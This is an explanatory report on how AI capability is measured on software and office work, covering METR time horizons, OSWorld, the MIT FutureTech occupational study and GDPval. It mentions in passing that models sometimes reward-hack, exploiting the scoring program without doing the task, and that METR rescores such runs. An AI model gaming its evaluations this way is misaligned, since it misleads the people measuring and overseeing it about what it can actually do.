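# Measuring AI capability and economic impact outside software work

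## How a time horizon is measured on software tasks

Economists and computer scientists measure both what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how it affects an economy. They test AI models and count the successes, ask professionals to compare a model's work with a colleague's, run experiments in offices and call centres, and search payroll records and national accounts for signs of change. These methods give results in different units, so a large gain on one can come with little or no change on another.

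The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced it in March 2025 using software tasks. Researchers have since applied it, or similar measures, to other kinds of office work, and those uses share its method and its weaknesses.

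METR wanted a single vertical axis on which to plot many years of AI progress, its researcher David Rein explained in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks usually used to test AI models, don't provide one. Models do badly on a new benchmark, improve over a year or two, and then score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. A harder benchmark replaces it, but the two sets of scores have no common unit. Human working time can serve as this axis because a task from any benchmark takes a person some number of seconds, minutes or hours.

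### Timing people and running models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person between one and 30 seconds. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, and seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Picking the shell script (a file of system commands) out of four file names takes a person three seconds, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips. All the tasks are checkable, meaning that a program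 can score the result quickly and automatically.

Rein gave several reasons for staying with software. The dangers METR worries about most depend on skill in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and AI developers have concentrated on the same skills. Code is also far easier to check automatically than a summary or a short story. Rein acknowledged that a test in the field developers care about most will overstate what models can do in fields developers have neglected.

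To find out how long each task takes, METR hired skilled people in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. On the longer tasks, about half of the attempts reached the target (286 of 558).

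The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people took one hour, one hour and eight hours, the ordinary average would be three hours and 20 minutes, while the geometric mean (the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8) is two hours. Rein's reason for using it was that completion times differ between people by multiples, and one very slow worker should not dominate the figure. METR leaves out failed attempts. Rein conceded that a competent person's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but thought METR would need many more attempts per task to use that evidence well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

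METR timed skilled people who had never seen the project they were working on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new results, compares these low-context workers to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues tested how much context matters in a small experiment on METR's own code. Contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix a set of issues. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and fell below what the maintainers' times predicted. If those ratios held generally, which a handful of issues cannot establish, a "two-hour" task would take someone who knew the project seven to 24 minutes.

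METR then has each model try the same tasks in several independent runs, eight per task in the 2025 paper and six in current practice. The model is connected to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read files and work through many steps. Staff check the results for reward hacks, runs in which the model got its score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore those runs. METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Where a task gives a graded score, it sets the pass mark at a human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

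### From success rates to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues found that success falls steadily as the logarithm of human time rises. On a logarithmic scale every doubling covers the same distance, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to 16. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that psychologists use to relate a person's chance of answering a test question to its difficulty. In logarithms to base 2, the formula is:

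P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the predicted chance of success on a task, and t is the task's human time. Fitting the formula to the model's successes and failures gives h and b. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, b, determines how steeply P falls each time t doubles.

For a model with h = 2 hours and b = 0.6, a 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and P is about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, and P is about 23%. P falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the model fails some tasks much shorter than its horizon and completes some much longer ones.

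The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, a factor of about five, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, compared with two hours at 50%. With a steeper slope of 1.2, the 80% horizon would be 54 minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ considerably in how far a user can rely on them.

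OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, comes close to the worked example. According to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, METR's first estimate of its time horizon was two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.56. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models. Both horizons had doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days.

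METR does not publish a 99% horizon. In the worked example, the formula would put it at about 36 seconds, far shorter than the tasks of interest. METR would need a large number of very short tasks to check such a figure, and a single faulty task could shift it.

A 50% success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Someone who repeats one particular two-hour task may therefore see it succeed every time or fail every time.

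The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty changes with human time from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

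### Misreadings of the number

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, though it is often mistaken for the time an AI can work unattended. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where every fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

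An eight-hour horizon refers to software tasks that would take a newcomer eight hours, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically, so the horizon is not the length of job that AI can replace. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, which is the paper's best reason for taking the trend in horizons more seriously than their level. METR expects horizons outside software to range over several orders of magnitude.

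Records from inside AI companies suggest that agents succeed less often at real work than their time horizons predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. A model with a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed on nearly 90% of tasks that long. METR's estimate for the best public models that November was roughly 27 hours. Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured, if OpenAI's estimates assume people who already know the project. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets the gap as a sign that the benchmark fails to describe real work.

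### The trend from March 2025 to November 2026

When METR introduced the measure, the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with some sign that progress had sped up since 2024.

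In January 2026 METR replaced the test suite with one of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. Older models had shorter estimated horizons on the new suite and newer models had longer ones, so the trend became steeper. Since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with every 165 days on the old one. METR attributed the change mostly to the choice of tasks, which had followed no rigid rule. The table below gives METR's new estimates and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shortly after joining METR.

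| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
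| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row shows a model nearing the limit of what the test can measure. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR also knew least about how long those hard tasks take people. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the others. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, when METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

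On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on harder tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on the new checkable tasks. Growth from one hour to 27 over 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, though the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed a looser figure from the news site The Information of about a work week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap between 27 and 40 hours is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6, and Faisal noted that most human times in the new suite are also estimates. The update also included open-ended tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI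 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised the results as showing that models remained weaker on these tasks than at coding.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of any single horizon. Easy tasks in a suite raise every model's measured horizon but leave the growth rate much the same. ErnestScribbler tested this by varying the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between workers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could mean the true doubling time is different.

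### Capability, exposure, adoption and economic effect

A time horizon measures capability, meaning what a system achieves on set tasks when testers give it suitable tools and enough computing power. People often make forecasts about jobs directly from a capability figure, without considering two other quantities.

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers commonly build it from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that covers roughly 900 occupations and lists the tasks in each, with ratings of how important they are and how often workers do them. A person or a language model marks the tasks that AI could do or speed up, and the share of marked tasks becomes the occupation's score. If a rater marked eight of an insurance claims handler's 20 tasks, the handler's exposure would be 40%. The score is a judgment about what AI could do,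 so a rater can assign it even if nobody has used AI to handle a claim.

Adoption is whether and how much people and firms use AI. An insurer whose handlers have high exposure may forbid the tools for fear of leaking medical records, or may buy them and find that half the staff never open them. Researchers measure adoption with surveys and AI companies' usage records. Adoption can rise quickly without any change in capability, for instance when a firm puts an existing model into software its staff already use.

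Economic effect is the resulting change in output, wages, employment or prices. The earlier quantities are a poor guide to this too. Claims handlers who use AI every day may spend the time they save checking its summaries. Even if they close files faster, the insurer may not pay out any sooner, because most of the time a claim takes is spent waiting for a garage to send an estimate. An insurer that gains may employ fewer handlers, or it may cut its premiums, attract new customers and need more handlers to serve them.

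## Time horizons for work outside software

Researchers have made two direct attempts to measure time horizons for other kinds of work. METR made the first in July 2025, by inferring them from scores other groups had published. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked experienced workers to rate AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations. Both groups fitted nearly the same type of S-shaped curve, but METR found that success usually falls steeply as tasks get longer, while the MIT group found that it barely falls, in which case a time horizon means little.

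### METR's estimates from other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* covers nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark publishes a model's result on each task, or separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR could fit both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. Other benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its software tasks, then found the horizon at which the curve's average predicted score across all tasks equals the published score.

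On a benchmark with equal numbers of one-minute, four-minute and 16-minute tasks, the formula predicts that a model with a horizon of eight minutes and a slope of 0.6 will succeed on 86% of the shortest tasks, 65% of the middle group and 35% of the longest, an average of 62%. A model that scores 62% therefore gets a horizon of eight minutes if the slope is assumed to be 0.6. The assumed slope matters little at this score, since a slope of 0.3 would give 13 minutes. It matters much more for a model that scores 90%, because the horizon is then far beyond the longest task. A slope of 0.6 gives 77 minutes, while 0.3 gives about 13 hours.

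METR warned of errors like this. It also tried the shortcut on its own software tasks and compared the results with a better estimate it had for them. The two differed by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. The human times were rougher than in the software study. METR's Thomas Kwa timed a sample of mathematics contest problems by working through them. For programming puzzles, Kwa used times remembered from preparing for job interviews: eight minutes for an easy puzzle, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one.

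In spring 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs and websites as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most. They were growing about as fast, which put computer use roughly two years behind.

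Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR considered Tesla's software successful at an hour-long task if it drove for an hour without the driver having to take over. METR took the average distance between takeovers from a website that collects drivers' reports and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers come at a constant average rate of one an hour, half of all drives will need one within 42 minutes, so METR multiplied the average by 0.69. The resulting horizon for Tesla's software doubled about every 20 months. Drivers may have used the software only where they trusted it, and METR thought that Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of Tesla.

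The time-horizon method failed on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that line puts the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours of video. METR did not accept this figure, because a person with a video player can skip to the right moment, so a video's length is not the time a person needs. A question about an hour-long video also need not take more steps to answer than one about a short clip. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the result, METR used a benchmark that marks the segments each question depends on, but the length of those segments also made little or no difference. The price clients paid for freelance programming jobs did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do them either.

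Because of these failures, METR set a rule for when a horizon is meaningful. If more than half the models tested on a benchmark have a slope below 0.25, METR leaves the benchmark out of its main analysis. At a slope of 0.25, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. For those benchmarks, METR preferred to report plain percentages.

The nine benchmarks also leave out most office work. METR pointed out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Few other benchmarks could fill this gap because few report how long their tasks take people, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes in a survey of research on long tasks.

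### Computer use in 2026

METR's figure for computer use rested mainly on OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks that take people a median of about two minutes. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025), the best system in May 2025 completed a little over 40% of them, compared with about 73% for people. By August 2026 the benchmark no longer separated the best systems. Claude Fable 5 was completing 86% of the tasks in a corrected version, according to results reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), and a specialized agent had reached 90%.

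*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a much harder successor from the benchmark's developers, led by the research group XLANG Lab. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours and cover document preparation, finance, research, design and other work. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the policy, use an old web portal, match receipts to bank charges and find an employee's details in an earlier report. It also has to notice an email that changes the task partway through, and ask the user about a discrepancy before submitting.

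Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the old tasks but 20.6% of the new ones. Success rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks expected to take a person under 45 minutes, no model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any longer task. The agents could click and type well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived late, guessed when they should have asked, and seldom checked their own work. Because some tasks that people find easy were hard for the agents, *OSWorld 2.0* describes progress in time horizons as transferring only partially to computer use.

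METR's shortcut gives a rough estimate. If every task had the median length and the slope were 0.6, Opus 4.8's horizon would be about 13 minutes based on its score on the old benchmark and about 20 minutes based on its score on the new one. These estimates agree fairly well, given that the typical tasks in the two benchmarks differ in length by a factor of 48. METR had estimated a software horizon of about 12 hours for the slightly older Opus 4.6, so horizons in mid-2026 were still roughly 35 to 55 times as long for software as for computer use. This ratio is imprecise because the software estimate has a wide interval.

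Newer models do considerably better. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% of tasks completed, which implies a horizon of about an hour by the same arithmetic. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run, so the score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Headlines often quote partial scores instead, such as Fable 5.1's 77.9% and the 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These give credit for each intermediate result an agent gets right. On the original release, Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% while finishing about a fifth of the tasks. A horizon depends on finished tasks, as does practical use such as getting an expense claim paid.

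### The MIT FutureTech study

The second attempt, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers far more occupations. It examines whether AI overtakes people on narrow bands of tasks in quick succession or improves on nearly everything at once. The answer depends on how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, a small improvement takes a model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks of a certain length, while its success on shorter and longer tasks hardly changes. If it falls gradually, the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length.

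The study started from the 18,786 tasks in the O*NET database. GPT-4 selected the 11,768 on which it judged a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which removed most physical work. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of about 150 words for each task, with all the information needed to do it. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios, while GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work products, covers 44 occupations. Five models, drawn from 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario in at most 700 words.

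The raters were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They were not told that AI had written the answers. They confirmed that a scenario was realistic, scored each answer from one to nine according to how a manager would receive it, and estimated how long the task would take a person. A seven means the answer meets the minimum standard and is usable without edits, an eight means it is as good as an average worker's, and a nine means it is better. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates, and ended up with 60,845 ratings.

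The models succeeded, meaning they scored seven or more, 60.0% of the time. They matched an average worker 49.7% of the time and surpassed one 27.0% of the time. The table gives success rates and slopes for some of the 22 job families. The slope, as Mertens and colleagues report it, is the change in the log-odds of success for a *tenfold* increase in human time, so a negative slope means that the models succeed less often on longer tasks.

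| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Average human time | Slope per tenfold increase (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 (0.06) |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 (0.06) |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 (0.06) |
| Sales | 2,965 | 62.6% | 4.8 hours | −0.18 (0.08) |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 (0.07) |
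| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | +0.07 (0.20) |
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 (0.11) |

For tasks that take ten times as long, the chance of a usable answer is about seven percentage points lower in management and about three points lower in office support. Management's lower success rate may be partly due to length, since its tasks take about five times as long on average as office support tasks. At the study's overall rate of decline, that difference in length would account for roughly five of the eight percentage points between their success rates.

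Legal work has the lowest success rate of all 22 families, and its estimated success rate rises slightly with task length. This slope is based on about 120 scenarios, too few to tell whether longer legal tasks are harder but enough to rule out a fall like the one METR found in software. In half of the families, the slope is indistinguishable from zero.

### What a flat curve does to a horizon

The line that Mertens and colleagues fitted through all the ratings is:

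logit(success) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. At 50% success the odds are even and the logit is zero, so log₁₀(minutes) is 1.02 / 0.27, or 3.78. This gives a 50% time horizon of about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. At 80% success the logit is 1.386 and log₁₀(minutes) is −1.36, which gives an 80% time horizon of 0.044 minutes, or less than three seconds.

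Taken at face value, the estimates imply that these models would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two and a half weeks of work, but less than 80% of the time on tasks that take several seconds. The study included few tasks near either length. Nine in ten took people 25 hours or less, and hardly any took less than a minute. The curve stays near 60% across the range where most of the data lie, so the points where it crosses 50% and 80% depend on extending a nearly level line a long way in both directions.

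Small changes in the standard for success change the horizon greatly. The main analysis accepts a score of seven. If success instead requires matching an average worker, a score of eight, the fitted line gives a 50% horizon of about 2.6 hours. If it requires surpassing an average worker, the horizon is a fifth of a second.

METR's rule leads to the same conclusion once the slopes are in the same units. Doubling a number adds 0.301 to its base-10 logarithm, so a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is 0.27 × 0.301, or about 0.08 per doubling. METR's cut-off is 0.25 and its software average is 0.6. Personal care, the steepest job family, reaches only 0.12. Mertens and colleagues also fitted each model separately, and with few exceptions the curves were no steeper than the combined one. METR would have left this data set out and reported the percentages.

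The table below compares the study's line with a METR-style curve that has the same 50% horizon.

| Human time | Success with a slope of 0.08 (MIT line) | Success with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 98% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 88% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 hours | 43% | 12% |
| 80% time horizon | 2.6 seconds | 20 hours |

Both models have a 50% time horizon of 100 hours, but the model on the left would get more than a third of an employer's one-hour tasks wrong, while the employer could give nearly all of them to the model on the right.

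A flat curve also makes progress look faster. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task the best models of each period could complete at a given success rate, measured in human time, doubled every 2.7 months. Taken alone, that figure would make office work one of the fastest-moving fields. In the underlying fit, the log-odds of success fall by 0.308 for each tenfold increase in task time and rise by 0.411 a year. Dividing 0.411 by 0.308 gives 1.33, so the horizon grows by 1.33 factors of ten a year, which is 4.4 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. With METR's steeper slope of 0.6 per doubling, the same yearly gain would lengthen the horizon by only 0.69 doublings a year, or one every 17 or 18 months.

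Success rates improve equally in both cases, with a task at 60% reaching about 69% a year later. By this measure, AI was improving faster at software than at office tasks. METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, adds about 1.0 to the log-odds of success each year at a slope of 0.6 per doubling. That is two and a half times the MIT figure.

Mertens and colleagues make the same point with a diagram. If a line is almost level, raising it slightly moves the crossing point far to the right, though hardly any more tasks succeed. They therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates at a fixed task length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace held, models would produce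 a minimally acceptable answer to most of the study's tasks 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. The researchers call this an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. Their newest model dates from August 2025, so the forecast has not yet been tested against later models.

### Why longer tasks should be harder

One explanation of why length predicts difficulty is that long tasks are chains of steps, and one bad step ruins the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reduced this idea to a single assumption: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Success then decays as a radioactive substance does:

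P = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why a model that can do a day's work can't simply repeat itself to do two days' work. It has an even chance of completing each day's work, so it completes both days' work only a quarter of the time.

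Ord's model has no separate slope to fit, so its 80% horizon is always 32% of its 50% horizon. This is because three stretches of work that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR had measured the 80% horizon at 25% of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own. Near the 50% point, the model's slope is about 1 per doubling of task length, compared with 0.6 for METR's software tasks and 0.08 for the MIT study's tasks.

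The chain account implies that how steeply success falls with task length should depend on how tightly a task's steps are linked. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports this with more than 10,000 runs of language models on artificial tasks of adjustable length. Success fell fastest on a task in which one early wrong edit spoils every later step. Task structure seemed to matter almost as much as model strength.

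The assumption of a *constant* failure rate is less well supported. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), errors compounded faster than Ord's model predicts in some systems and more slowly in others. One of the ten models had a 22% success rate on tasks about four times as long as the short ones, where independent steps would have given 33%. Average success across all ten fell from 76% on the short tasks to 50% on the longer ones, compared with about 34% if steps were independent.

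A constant failure rate doesn't fit human results well either. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figure combines results from people of different ability.

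Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate declined for every model, and more sharply for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably have no fixed half-life.

A declining rate can be an illusion, however, as Ord had noted from the start. Suppose half the tasks in a set are easy for their length, half are hard, and the failure rate within each task is constant. Almost all the hard tasks fail once they are more than moderately long, so the long tasks that still succeed are the easy ones, and the failure rate across the set seems to drop with length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the shape METR fits can never rule out a rising failure rate within tasks. They can rule out a constant rate only if the slope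 is above about 0.69 per doubling, and METR's software average is 0.6. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs found evidence against a declining rate for five leading models, but it relied on assumptions that the data could not confirm. Experiments that vary the length of one task would be a better test.

For office work, it matters more that mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the overall curve. Mertens and colleagues show the same effect in a formula for their own slope, which equals the rate at which dependent steps accumulate as tasks get longer, divided by the amount of random scatter in the outcomes. A slope close to zero could mean that a ten-hour office task has hardly more steps that must go right than a one-hour task, or that a lot of noise in the tasks or ratings hides a real effect.

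### Why the two studies disagree

The scenarios are the most likely reason. One of the five-minute tasks in the MIT study asks a restaurant worker to write three separate checks for a table of five, with happy-hour discounts, two tax rates and a gift card. One of the week-long tasks asks a training specialist to design a nine-month program for future managers at a firm of 1,200 people, with a $150,000 budget. The models answered both with a single text of at most 700 words, which is enough to complete the checks but only to outline the program. A specialist would spend most of the week finding things out, talking to managers and unions, and revising. The scenario had already supplied the facts, and GPT-5 had rejected any scenario that a language model couldn't answer from the prompt. The human time therefore covers the whole job, while the success rate covers only a small part of it, which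 is about the same size from task to task.

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out work with files, software and other people. They argue that the word limit did little harm, since 84% of answers were under 600 words, and that any harm to longer tasks would have made the curve steeper. The second argument is right if the raters held a 600-word answer to the standard of a week's work. If they judged it as a reasonable outline, the limit made the curve flatter.

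Ho uses email to show how much a model's usefulness depends on the facts it is given. Most emails take well under an hour to write and models write them easily, but people still write their own because the model lacks facts such as what the sender said at lunch or wants from the recipient. Mertens similarly told MIT Sloan's Seb Murray that the success rates are not the share of tasks that firms could automate today (*How will AI automation hit*).

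Lenient rating may also help explain the flat slope. The median score was seven, the lowest that counts as success, so slightly generous ratings would turn many failures into successes. Equal leniency at every task length would raise the curve without flattening it, and the slope was just as flat when Mertens and colleagues required a score of eight or nine. Leniency that grows with task length would flatten the curve, and it could arise if errors in longer tasks are harder to spot. A worker can see that a restaurant check charges two parties in full for a starter they shared, as one model's did, but faults in a nine-month training plan might show up only after months of using it.

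Errors in the human times also flatten the slope, because they place some long tasks among short ones and some short tasks among long ones. METR timed people doing the work, while the MIT raters estimated the times, usually after reading the answers. Mertens and colleagues simulated the effect by starting with a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in time, their figure for METR, and adding random errors to the times until the slope shrank to their own −0.27. To produce the whole gap, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. They are probably right that errors can't explain all of it. But errors of a factor of two or three would still explain part of it, and those are easy to imagine when someone is guessing how long a week-long project takes.

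Very short tasks don't explain the difference. METR's suite has many tasks that take a few seconds, which nearly every model gets right, and the MIT study has almost none. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, between two and 30 minutes, doesn't explain the difference either, because most of the MIT tasks took between one and ten hours.

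Mertens and colleagues favor another explanation, that the kinds of work differ. METR's tasks have definite right answers, while much office work has many acceptable ones. This is plausible, but their own table is evidence against it as the main reason. If occupation explained the difference, computer and mathematical work should resemble METR's software tasks, but its slope is −0.29, almost the same as management's. The computer and mathematical category includes jobs such as training staff to use new software, so the comparison isn't clean, but a difference that large should still be partly visible.

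*OSWorld 2.0* supports the same conclusion with a contrasting result. Many of its tasks are office work, such as expense claims, purchase orders and insurance forms. The agents had to find the facts themselves across several programs, and mostly automatic checks decided whether the final result was right. Under those conditions, success fell with task length, to zero on the longest tasks, but partial scores stayed high. The best agent earned more than half of the available credit while failing to finish most of the tasks. An answer that gets most things right is close to what a rater might pass as minimally sufficient.

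## Blind grading of professional work products

Researchers can also give an AI system a whole assignment, with the files a professional would receive, and ask people in the field to compare its work with a professional's. The usual measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Unlike a time horizon, this measure needs no assumption about how difficulty grows with task length. Two tests published in autumn 2025 produced very different results. The best model nearly matched experienced professionals on OpenAI's GDPval, but the best agent failed 39 out of 40 projects on the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

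### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, the team chose about five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. GPT-4o labelled every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not, and the team weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. Workers in the 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and real estate brokers, earn about $3 trillion a year.

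People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product the professional made in response. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI released 220 of them, five for each occupation, and ran its main comparisons on those. Half of the 220 take a professional five hours or more, according to the task writers and the colleagues who checked their estimates.

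A grader from the same occupation reads the request and files, then ranks two or more unlabelled products. This takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged every attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

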